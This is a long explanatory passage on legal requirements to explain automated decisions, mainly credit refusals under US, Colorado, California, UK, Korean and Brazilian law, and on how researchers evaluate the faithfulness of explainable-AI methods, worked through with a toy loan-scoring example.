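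The CFPB is the main federal regulator of consumer finance. *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that its circulars are addressed to everyone who enforces federal consumer finance law, including state attorneys general and banking regulators. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Lenders may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific reasons, and failing to understand their own methods is no defence.

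This is a conditional version of Rudin's proposal to forbid black boxes in high-stakes decisions. A lender could use a neural network if it could reliably find the principal reasons for each refusal. In a footnote, the CFPB doubted that post-hoc methods would always be good enough. It wrote that these explanations approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

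The footnote is right that surrogates and LIME are approximations, but a counterfactual need not be one, because the lender can check it by rerunning its model. Even an exact calculation can produce a poor reason, as it did when Shapley values put payment history on the applicant's list. A lender therefore has to validate both its arithmetic and its method of choosing reasons.

In Circular 2023-03, issued that September, the CFPB (2023) addressed the checklist of common reasons on Regulation B's sample forms. A lender may not simply tick the closest reason on the list. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023), the checklist is enough only if its reasons are specific and include the principal reasons for the decision. The law firm Venable (2023) cites an example from Regulation B: a lender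 that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The lender in the loan example has a similar problem, because one box on the sample form says that income is insufficient for the amount of credit requested, but the lender's model never considers the amount.

The circular was stricter about unusual data. According to Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), if a lender lowered someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would be too vague a reason, and the lender would need to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods bought.

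The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 guidance documents that it withdrew while it reviewed its guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give specific reasons, which is in ECOA itself. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* points out that such guidance never had the force of law. Most of Circular 2022-03 restates Regulation B and its commentary, which the Bureau did not withdraw with the circulars. A lender that can't identify the factors behind a refusal still can't describe them accurately. Lenders no longer have the Bureau's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, its warning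 about post-hoc methods or its examples of vague reasons, but state attorneys general and courts can still reach the same conclusions from the regulation.

### Colorado

ECOA covers only credit, so Americans rejected by an employer have no comparable federal right to reasons. Colorado tried to fill this gap in 2024 with a broad law on high-risk AI, but it never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, the governor signed a narrower replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in lending, employment, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.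 If an automated system "materially influences" a decision against someone, the company that used it must describe the decision and the system's part in it within 30 days. The person may then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give the company 60 days to fix a violation first.

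The statute does not explicitly require the company to give reasons. The August draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require it to state the "principal reason(s)" specifically, a requirement worded like the one in federal credit law. If a reason rested on a score, the company would also have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. The refused applicant would learn that she scored 30, which ECOA does not entitle her to know. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* advises employers that they could not use a recruitment tool in Colorado if its vendor could not produce the principal reasons for each result.

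A lender can send one notice for both federal and state law, but only if it satisfies both. A notice that said only "Your income was too low" would not be enough in Colorado, because it does not mention the model. The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents lenders, welcomed the draft's guidance on when a federal notice is sufficient.

The revised draft that the department issued on 6 October presumes that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome agreed with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may independently reach the system's conclusion. That is true, but a company can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent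 review, which the applicant has no access to. Crenshaw also objects to disclosing scores, because people could use them to work out how a model operates. One score reveals little, but someone who collected scores for all eight possible applications could reconstruct the lender's whole formula. The final rules were still pending at the public hearing on 26 October, and the Attorney General's office must adopt them before 1 January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

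### California

California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *California Privacy Protection Agency Announces Draft Regulatory Framework* reports that the statute behind them called for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase also used in the GDPR. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that people may ask what the system is for, how it processed their information, what specific output it produced and how the business used that output. With some exceptions, a business must also let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. But the rules apply only if the system substantially replaces human judgement. A business can avoid them if each case is reviewed by someone who understands the output, considers the other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Loan applicants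 may get little from the rules, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including much of what lenders hold about their customers.

### The United Kingdom, South Korea and Brazil

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened it by replacing Article 22 with provisions that allow companies to make fully automated decisions in most cases. A company must give people information about significant decisions of this kind and let them put their case, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. People can still request meaningful information about the logic involved. However, the Court of Justice decided SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet after Brexit, so British courts may take account of them but do not have to follow them.

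Three South Korean laws impose overlapping duties. The Credit Information Act lets people ask whether a lender or credit agency assessed them automatically and, if so, request the result, the main criteria and an outline of the data. The Personal Information Protection Act has given people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions since March 2024. The AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, treats loan screening as a high-impact use. Businesses that provide high-impact systems must plan how to explain the results and main criteria as far as this is technically feasible. A lender could therefore argue that its model is too opaque to explain, an excuse the CFPB rejected in the United States.

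In Brazil, Article 20 of the general data protection law lets people request a review of fully automated decisions that affect their interests, including those about credit. The law does not require a human to do the review. If asked, the company must also provide clear and adequate information about its criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrecy. If it withholds this information as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. An older law on credit records, from 2011, entitles people to know the "main elements and criteria" of a risk analysis, again subject to business secrecy.

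### Principal reasons, logic and main elements

The letter to the refused applicant might differ considerably across the three most common formulas. The examples below are plausible readings, since neither the GDPR nor the AI Act prescribes any wording.

| Formula | Main source | What the letter might say | What it might leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| principal reasons | ECOA and Regulation B | Your income was too low. | the points, the threshold and the use of a model |
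| logic involved | GDPR, Article 15 | Everyone starts with 20 points. You gained 10 for low debt and needed 60. A high income would have added 30. | why the lender chose these rules |
| main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Our model gave you a low score, mainly because of your income. A loan officer reviewed the score and refused the loan. | how the model calculated the score |

American law requires the shortest explanation but covers the most people. A borrower does not have to show, or even suspect, that a machine made the decision. The GDPR requires more detail about a narrower set of decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act covers the human's part in the decision as well as the system's, which matters if a loan officer had discretion. Its wording is the vaguest of the three, and a lender could argue that the "main elements" of a decision include no numbers.

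None of these legal wordings clearly requires the lender to justify its rules, and the American commentary expressly excuses it from doing so. The American and European rules are more alike on accuracy. Regulation B's commentary requires the lender's stated reasons to describe the factors "actually considered or scored", while the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". An explanation that is convincing but inaccurate fails both tests, but neither authority specifies how to measure accuracy.

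A SHAP chart alone does not satisfy any of the legal formulas. The lender would have to decide which factors in the chart count as principal reasons. To explain the logic, it would have to give the threshold and say whom it compared the applicant with. Article 86 would also require it to say what its staff did with the score, which no analysis of the model can reveal.

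## What the surveys say makes an explanation good

The law requires explanations to be accurate but does not specify how to check this. Researchers have proposed more than 400 metrics for judging explanations. Surveys of the field broadly agree that an explanation should be true to the model, short, stable and believable, but they agree much less on what to call these qualities and how to measure them.

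### Three levels of evaluation

Many surveys divide the tests as Doshi-Velez and Kim did in 2017, by who takes part and how realistic the task is:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations, for instance, and researchers check whether they spot more errors.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. The participants are usually lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than experts.
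- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. A computer calculates a proxy, meaning a number that stands in for quality, such as the length of the explanation.

In an application-grounded test, the lender would send its letters to refused applicants and record how many found a mistake in their data or later got a loan. In a human-grounded test, the lender could show volunteers the applicant's SHAP chart and ask what change would have got her the loan. A volunteer who answered "a clean payment history" would fail this task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call counterfactual simulation. They also suggest asking people to predict the model's output or choose the better of two explanations. A functionally grounded test might check how often a surrogate reaches the same decision as the model, and the global surrogate for the loan formula would score eight out of eight.

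Proxies cost less than tests with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once such tests have shown that they work. For example, it makes sense to reward a method for producing shorter decision trees if studies have already shown that people understand short trees better. Proxies may also suit methods that are still immature, or cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. In 2017, it was still unknown which proxies predict success in which real tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed building a large table, with a row for each task and a column for each method, to look for patterns, but admitted that each cell would need an expensive experiment.

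There are also reasons to evaluate explanations without user studies. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) cites critics who argue that simple explanations close to what people expect do better in these studies, so methods that accurately describe a strange model do worse. If a lender's model relied on which web browser applicants use, for example, an accurate explanation would look absurd, and people could not tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the explanation method.

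The three levels therefore test different things, since people cannot see whether an explanation is faithful to a black box and a computer cannot determine whether an applicant has understood her letter. Tests with people also differ in what they measure. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) reports that Chromik and Schuessler separate satisfaction, comprehension and the performance of a person and an AI system working as a team. For example, an applicant could be satisfied with a polite letter that she has misunderstood.

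### Earlier surveys

The best-known early surveys dealt mainly with explanation methods and treated evaluation as a side issue. Adadi and Berrada found in 2018 that only 5% of the papers they analysed evaluated their method and quantified the result. In the same year, Guidotti and colleagues sorted methods by the problem they solve: explaining a whole model, inspecting one property of it, explaining a single outcome, or building a transparent model from the start. They wanted explanations to be understandable, to imitate the black box closely and to predict real outcomes well. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the survey by Arrieta and colleagues that made the disputed claim about simulatable models, recorded a sharp rise in publications around 2018.

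Two surveys from 2021 gave evaluation more space. Vilone and Longo reviewed 36 metrics and drew up a taxonomy that later authors have adapted, including in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), which uses it to separate objective metrics from other kinds of evaluation. Zhou and colleagues divided the quality of an explanation into interpretability, which covers clarity, breadth and brevity, and fidelity, which covers completeness and soundness. According to Gipiškis and Kurasova's *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), Zhou and colleagues found that metrics for feature attributions mostly measured soundness, while metrics for explanations that use a simpler model or examples mostly measured simplicity. The loan surrogate is simple, so it would do well on the metrics that researchers usually apply to its type, even though it is wrong about payment history.

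### How researchers test new methods

Nauta and colleagues wanted to know how inventors of explanation methods test them. They searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and similar items left 494. They kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a machine-learning model. Of these, 312 introduced a new method.

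Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable. About 58% used a quantitative metric, and 22% included a study with users. Only 23% of the papers with user studies tested domain experts, which is about 5% of all the papers. The share that relied on anecdotes fell over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

Anecdotes are weak evidence because authors can pick the examples that look best. Even a fair sample mostly shows whether the explanations match what the authors expected to see. For example, a heatmap for the wolf and husky classifier that highlights the snow looks wrong to anyone who expects it to highlight the animal, but it correctly shows a flaw in the model, which relies on the snow to tell the animals apart.

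To compare the quantitative tests, Nauta and colleagues condensed the literature on what makes a good explanation into twelve properties, which they call Co-12 because each name begins with "Co". Some concern the content of an explanation, others its presentation, and the rest its relation to the user. Most papers with a quantitative test measured only one or two of the twelve. Coherence, which is how well an explanation fits people's existing beliefs, was a common choice among the 73 papers that measured exactly one. Measuring coherence is more systematic than relying on anecdotes, but it does not show whether the explanation is true.

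The review lists 29 ways to measure the properties without users. These cover all twelve properties, but few papers measured some of them. Only two, for instance, measured whether an explanation's stated certainty was accurate. Nauta and colleagues recommend reporting several properties as a profile, perhaps in the style of a consumer label, because no method is likely to do well on all of them. Completeness and brevity, for example, conflict. They mention Herman's proposal to get the content right first and then simplify it for the reader. A lender could do this by calculating exactly which changes would get the applicant a loan, then deciding which to put in the letter.

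### The VXAI review

VXAI, a review by Dembinsky and colleagues, collects metrics rather than methods and covers only functionally grounded evaluation. It includes a paper only if the paper proposed a new metric or a variant of one. The team searched three databases, mainly for surveys, with the last search in January 2025, and then followed the references. They considered 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and included 362. Of those, 317 came from following references, 39 from other searches and colleagues' recommendations, and only 6 from the 673 papers found in the databases. Keyword searches worked badly because authors usually introduce a metric inside a paper about a new explanation method, and they share no vocabulary for metrics.

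Those 362 papers contain more than 400 metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues merged them into 41 groups, each containing metrics that measure much the same thing in much the same way. They left out four more metrics that they judged conceptually flawed or unrelated to any quality an explanation should have. They then matched each group to one or more of seven desiderata, or desirable qualities.

Dembinsky and colleagues consider fidelity the most important of the seven desiderata, since an explanation that need not be true can be anything. Suppose the lender sends every refused applicant the sentence "Your income was too low." It is short, takes no time to produce, covers every refusal and never changes, so it does well on five of the seven. Yet it is false for the applicant with a high income, high debt and missed payments, who scores 50. They place consistency and continuity next, then brevity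 and plausibility, and treat wide coverage and speed as a bonus. They accept that the order may change with the use.

VXAI also classifies metrics by how much they interfere with the model. Thirteen groups of metrics use only the explanation, sometimes with the applicant's data. Another 13 also use the model's outputs or internal activity, and seven alter the inputs. Metrics in these 33 groups can test a particular explanation where the lender uses it. The other eight groups require changing the model, or using special data or models for which the right explanation is known. They can help a lender choose between LIME and SHAP, but they can't check the explanation it is about to send to an applicant.

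Even a suitable metric may be hard to interpret, because few have a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing the result with that of a random explanation, which is a very low standard. They also warn against evaluating a method on something it already optimises. For example, a program that searches for the smallest change that would reverse a decision will score well on the size of the change.

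### The two lists side by side

The pairing in this table follows the comparison that Dembinsky and colleagues make between their own list and Co-12.

| Co-12 property | Definition | VXAI desideratum | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true to the model. | Fidelity | The explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. |
| Completeness | It covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible. | Fidelity | as above |
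| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations. | Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations, even if someone tries to manipulate them. |
| Consistency | Identical cases get identical explanations. | Consistency | Repeated runs give the same explanation. |
| Coherence | It fits what people know and believe. | Plausibility | It matches what people expect. |
| Contrastivity | It answers "why not?" or "what if?" | Plausibility | as above |
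| Compactness | It is short. | Parsimony | It is concise. |
| Covariate complexity | Its features, and the links between them, are easy to understand. | Parsimony | as above |
| Context | It suits the user's needs. | none, though plausibility covers part of it | |
| Composition | Its format and structure are clear. | none | |
| Confidence | It indicates how certain the model or the explanation is. | none | |
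| Controllability | The user can interact with it or correct it. | none | |
| none | | Coverage | Every case gets an explanation. |
| none | | Efficiency | The method is fast and works for many models. |

VXAI omits the last four Co-12 properties, mostly because they depend on particular users or describe how the explanation is presented. That is reasonable for a review of automated metrics, but it leaves out context, which the explanation "earn more" lacks when an applicant has no way to do so. Nauta and colleagues do list two automated measures of context. One simulates users to check whether explanations would help them with a task, such as choosing the better of two models. The other, like the proposal by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, assigns a penalty to each change a counterfactual recommends, and an infinite penalty to impossible changes such as getting younger. Someone still has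 to set the penalties, and the difficulty of a change differs from person to person.

Placing contrastivity under plausibility is also questionable. "With a high income, you would have got the loan" is useful because it answers the applicant's question, whether or not she finds it believable.

The two reviews define "fidelity" differently. Nauta and colleagues use it for one metric, the agreement between an explanation's outputs and the model's. Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and they treat agreement on outputs as one of many ways to measure that. The loan surrogate has perfect fidelity in the first sense but not in the second, because it is wrong about payment history. If a regulator asked the lender for evidence of fidelity without defining the term, the lender could truthfully report 100% fidelity.

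They also differ over consistency. Nauta and colleagues include the idea that two models with the same outputs should get the same explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this, because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. A method that always gave such models the same explanation would be consistent by Nauta and colleagues' definition but could be unfaithful to at least one of the models.

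In other cases, several words have nearly the same meaning. "Correctness", "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "soundness" all refer to whether an explanation accurately describes the model. "Continuity", "robustness" and "stability" usually refer to whether similar cases get similar explanations, though some authors also use "stability" for getting the same result twice. Gipiškis and Kurasova cite a survey by Pawlicki and colleagues, who identified close to a hundred metrics and found different calculations published under the same name. Two scores with the same name may therefore not be comparable.

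### What a count of papers can show

The two reviews count different things. Nauta and colleagues looked at how inventors of new methods test them, and found that a third did very little testing. This is good evidence of a weakness in the field, although the exact figures depend on which papers a survey covers. The twelve conferences did not include the main ones on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the 22% figure may be too low for the field as a whole. One also cannot read Adadi and Berrada's 5% and the later 58% as a simple rise in quantitative testing, because the surveys covered different papers.

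VXAI groups metrics by type and counts the papers that proposed each type. The median group has 5 papers, eight groups have only one, and the largest has 119. All 119 compare explanations with a supposedly right answer. In 50 of them, that answer comes from artificial data with a built-in rule. In the other 69, it comes from people who, for example, marked the important part of an image. If the model learned something else, a faithful explanation will get a low score. Most papers in the largest group therefore measure plausibility, and the group's size is not evidence that the metric can detect an unfaithful explanation.

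Similarly, a quality may have many metrics even if researchers cannot measure it well. Fidelity has 21 groups of metrics, counting three that address it only in part, because nobody has found a generally accepted way to measure it. Efficiency has one group because timing a program is easy.

Researchers may also choose a metric simply because it is convenient. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of systems that explain their own behaviour, found that many researchers preferred quantitative metrics because user studies take time, money and organisation. They chose whichever metric they thought suited the case. A metric that is quick to calculate and already available in software can become widely used before anyone has tested whether it works.

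Researchers can validate a metric by applying it to models whose reasoning they already know and checking whether it ranks true explanations above false ones. They can also check whether its scores predict how well people perform with the explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

### Software for calculating the metrics

Researchers no longer have to program most metrics themselves. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, present a free toolkit that can apply a metric with a line or so of code. They count 27 metrics in it, compared with one or two in each of three older packages, and sort them into six categories:

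- faithfulness (9 metrics), whether the features an explanation calls important really affect the output;
- localisation (6), whether a heatmap highlights the right region of an image;
- robustness (4), whether small changes to the input leave the explanation much the same;
- complexity (3), whether it uses few features;
- axiomatic metrics (3), whether it has certain mathematical properties;
- randomisation (2), whether it changes when someone scrambles the model or its training labels.

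The categories mix qualities of explanations with techniques for testing them. Randomisation, for example, is a way of testing faithfulness, and VXAI classifies it as such. Localisation mostly tests plausibility.

Hedström and colleagues warn that results can depend heavily on a metric's settings. For example, a common test of faithfulness replaces important pixels in an image, and the user's choice of replacement can change which explanation method scores best. Quantus displays warnings about such settings and lets users measure their influence. It makes tests easier to repeat, but also makes it easier to try several settings and report the most flattering result. A later tool, MetaQuantus, is meant to identify which metrics are reliable, a task that *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) calls meta-evaluation.

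*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the lender's situation because it uses tabular data, and three of its seven real datasets concern credit. It combines eleven metrics, eight for faithfulness and three for stability, with ready-trained models and public leaderboards. It also measures "fairness", meaning whether explanations are equally good for different groups, such as men and women. A model that discriminates against women could pass this test if the explanations described its discrimination equally well for both sexes.

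One benchmark uses a logistic regression trained on data about home-equity borrowers. It measures the share of each explanation method's top features that match a list of correct answers. Simple gradients and Integrated Gradients scored 1.000 and LIME 0.910, but SHAP scored only 0.195, not much better than the 0.149 for random numbers. A lender might conclude that it should stop using SHAP.

The more likely explanation is that the benchmark and SHAP measure different things. In a logistic regression, gradients rank the features in the same order as the model's coefficients, so they perfectly match a ranking based on those coefficients. SHAP values also depend on the reference applicant, which is why low debt can have a gradient of 10 and a SHAP value of 0 in the loan example. Both figures are correct, but a benchmark that counts only the gradient as correct will give SHAP a lower score because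 it compares applicants. Before using such a leaderboard, a lender has to decide whether to describe how sensitive the model is to debt in general or why one applicant scored lower than another.

### Evaluation Cards

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that anyone who introduces a metric should publish a standard form with it, called an XAI Evaluation Card. The idea comes from model cards, which document what a machine-learning model is for and how well it performs. They read eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and found that people who introduced metrics often did not say which quality their metric was meant to measure or when its results were valid. Few tested how sensitive a metric was to its settings, and some published no code.

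The card has four parts. The first identifies the metric, the quality it is supposed to measure and its level in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, so that nobody mistakes a calculation for evidence about people. The second lists the kinds of model and data it suits, and its assumptions. The third covers the available code, any evidence that the metric works, known failures and "gaming risk", meaning ways to get a good score without a better explanation. The last part compares the metric with others and gives the preferred one if their results conflict.

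The example card covers deletion AUC, a metric that removes features in order of their supposed importance and tracks how the model's confidence falls. The card lists the assumption that missing features are replaced sensibly. Under gaming risk, it notes that an explanation could score well by highlighting features whose removal makes the input look unnatural, so that the model's confidence collapses for the wrong reason. This is useful information that the score alone would not show. But the card describes the result as a "high" score, although a rapid fall in confidence makes the area under the curve small. Adding a line to the template for whether high or low is better would be an easy improvement.

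Gipiškis and Kurasova hope that conferences, starting with workshops, will add the card to their existing checklists, and that reviewers will eventually require it. They acknowledge that it cannot settle which qualities explanations should have, or whether one author's "faithfulness" means the same as another's "fidelity". It also relies on inventors to disclose the weaknesses of their own metrics, and sets no minimum standard of evidence. An inventor who has never tested a metric could say so on the card and still publish it, but readers would know it was untested.

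## Whether an explanation describes the model

The law may require a lender to give its real reasons, but nobody can find those reasons by inspecting a complex model and compare them with the lender's letter to the applicant. Researchers instead predict what changing the applicant's data or the model should do if the explanation is true, then make the change and check.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

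Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction" and plausible if it convinces people. A rejection letter that cites low income is plausible whether or not income affected the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, for instance when a judge trusts a false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

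Some researchers argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Similarly, a heatmap is not shown to be faithful by highlighting what an expert would highlight. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, warn that a heatmap may overlap a tumour more closely after extra training without the network relying more on the tumour.

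An explanation can help people with a task without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting didn't reflect how the system reached its answers.

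They would apply the same tests to models that their designers call inherently interpretable. Researchers once counted attention mechanisms, which give each word in a text a weight, as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights show what the network relies on. This is a good reason to be cautious about neural networks with an interpretable part, but it hardly affects the loan formula, because the formula is itself the explanation.

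Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model, task or group of similar cases, rather than as all or nothing. Like Rudin, they expect any simplified account of a model to be wrong somewhere, so a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one.

### Agreement with the model's decisions

If the explanation is itself a simple model, the obvious test is to count how often it agrees with the black box. This is the usual meaning of fidelity:

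fidelity = cases in which the two models decide alike / all cases

Suppose the lender summarises its loan model as "refuse if income is low, otherwise approve". The rule matches the lender's decision in seven of the eight possible cases, so its fidelity is 87.5%. The exception is the applicant with a high income, high debt and missed payments, (1,0,0), who scores 50. The lender refused her but the rule would approve her, so the rule cannot explain her refusal.

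The percentage also depends on which cases the lender counts. The rule is right about four of the five refused applications, or 80%. Its fidelity would be 100% if no real applicants had the combination (1,0,0), and 75% if a quarter of them did. A lender should therefore say whose applications it used. Even a rule with a high average can be wrong about an individual applicant.

Even perfect agreement with a model doesn't prove that an explanation describes it, as the global surrogate showed. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) add in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that explanations with similar fidelity can give inconsistent accounts of how the model reached its output.

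### Deletion and insertion

A SHAP chart or heatmap does not predict decisions, but it does rank the features, and a tester can remove them in that order. *RISE* (2018) proposed two versions of this test for images. In the deletion test, software blanks out the pixels from the most to the least important and tracks the model's confidence in its original answer. In the insertion test, it starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. With a good ranking, confidence should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test. The usual summary is the area under the curve:

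area = (1/n) · Σ ½ · (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ)

Here sₖ is the score after k of the n features have changed, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n. A small area is good for deletion and a large one for insertion. A related metric, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drops s₀ − sₖ, so larger values are better.

On a loan application, removing a feature means replacing it with a reference applicant's value. For example, the original applicant might be (0,1,0) and the reference applicant (1,1,1). A higher loan score favors approval, but the lender has to explain a refusal. Replacing the features responsible for the refusal should therefore raise the score quickly, so a larger area under the score curve indicates a better explanation.

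| Order of replacement | Scores | Area |
|---|---|---|
| income, history, debt | 30, 60, 80, 80 | 65 |
| income, debt, history | 30, 60, 60, 80 | 58.3 |
| history, income, debt | 30, 30, 80, 80 | 55 |

The test correctly gives the lowest score to the order that starts with payment history. The highest-scoring order comes from SHAP with the same reference applicant as the test, and the middle one comes from LIME with a narrow neighbourhood. SHAP scores higher than LIME because it shares the test's reference applicant, although LIME correctly showed that a clean history alone would gain this applicant nothing. If the test used the applicant who was only just approved, (1,1,0), as its reference, the SHAP and LIME orders would both score 55. A lender that picks the reference applicant for both its explanations and the test can partly decide the result in advance.

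Tests on images have the same weakness. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion begins near the original picture, while insertion begins from an arbitrary one that may look nothing like it. Maps that spread importance widely score better on insertion, while sharp maps score better on deletion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that optimises its rankings directly for deletion and insertion scores, and tests it with two ways of altering the images.

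OpenXAI, the benchmark that includes credit data, adds random noise to the features instead of using a reference case. It averages the size of the change in the prediction, |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is the altered case. The average should be large when the noise affects the top-ranked features and small when it affects the others. The tester still has to decide how much noise to add.

Correlated features are a problem for all these tests. Gipiškis and Kurasova list this among the known failures of deletion. If a model can get the same information from an applicant's salary and from her monthly bank deposits, removing her salary may barely change the score, so an explanation that correctly identified salary as a factor would do badly on the deletion test.

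### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

An explanation may simply name a few features without ranking them, as a refusal letter does. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two metrics for this case, which DeYoung and colleagues devised for text:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

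R is the set of named features, and s is now the model's support for the decision being explained. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the real reasons should weaken that support. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the real reasons should support the decision even without the other features.

A letter that names only income does well on both tests. Giving the applicant a high income raises her loan score from 30 to 60, so the refusal depended on her low income. Combining her low income with the reference applicant's low debt and clean payment history gives a score of 30, so low income is enough for a refusal. Payment history fails both tests, because correcting it leaves her score at 30, and someone whose only fault is missed payments scores 60 and gets the loan.

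The two metrics can also disagree. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant has both. Each is sufficient for the refusal, so removing only one changes nothing. A letter that named only the bankruptcy would get a perfect sufficiency score and a comprehensiveness score of zero.

### Infidelity and correlation

Other metrics test the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Yeh and colleagues' measure, infidelity, treats the attributions as a forecast of how the score will change:

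infidelity = average of (φ·Δ − [s(x) − s(x − Δ)])²

Δ is a change to the inputs, φ·Δ is the change in score that the attributions φ predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. Lower values are better.

Which method is more faithful, as measured by infidelity, depends on the choice of Δ, even when the formula, model and applicant stay the same. For the refused applicant, a high income alone adds 30 points, a clean history alone adds nothing, and both together add 50. For these three changes, narrow LIME, with weights of 30 and 0, predicts 30, 0 and 30. SHAP's contributions, read as weights of 40 and 10, predict 40, 10 and 50. If the tester changes income and history one at a time, LIME has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 100. If the tester always changes both together, LIME has 400 and SHAP has 0.

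Faithfulness correlation is more lenient. The tester replaces random groups of features and calculates the correlation between each group's total attribution and the resulting change in score. *Quantus* includes a similar metric, Faithfulness Estimate, which ranges from −1 to 1. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) selects it as well suited to tabular data. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution in a chart would leave the result unchanged. That is acceptable if the reader needs only the order of the features, but not if she wants to know how many points her income lowered her score.

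### Unrealistic inputs and retraining

Replacing features one at a time can create impossible cases. If the lender replaces a 20-year-old applicant's credit history with the reference applicant's 25-year history, the model will still return a score, but it was not trained on such cases, so the score may mean little.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy an image classifier loses because altered images are unfamiliar to it. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original network had failed mainly because the pictures were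 unfamiliar.

Their remedy is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the ranking.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the results for many noisy copies of an image, did much better.

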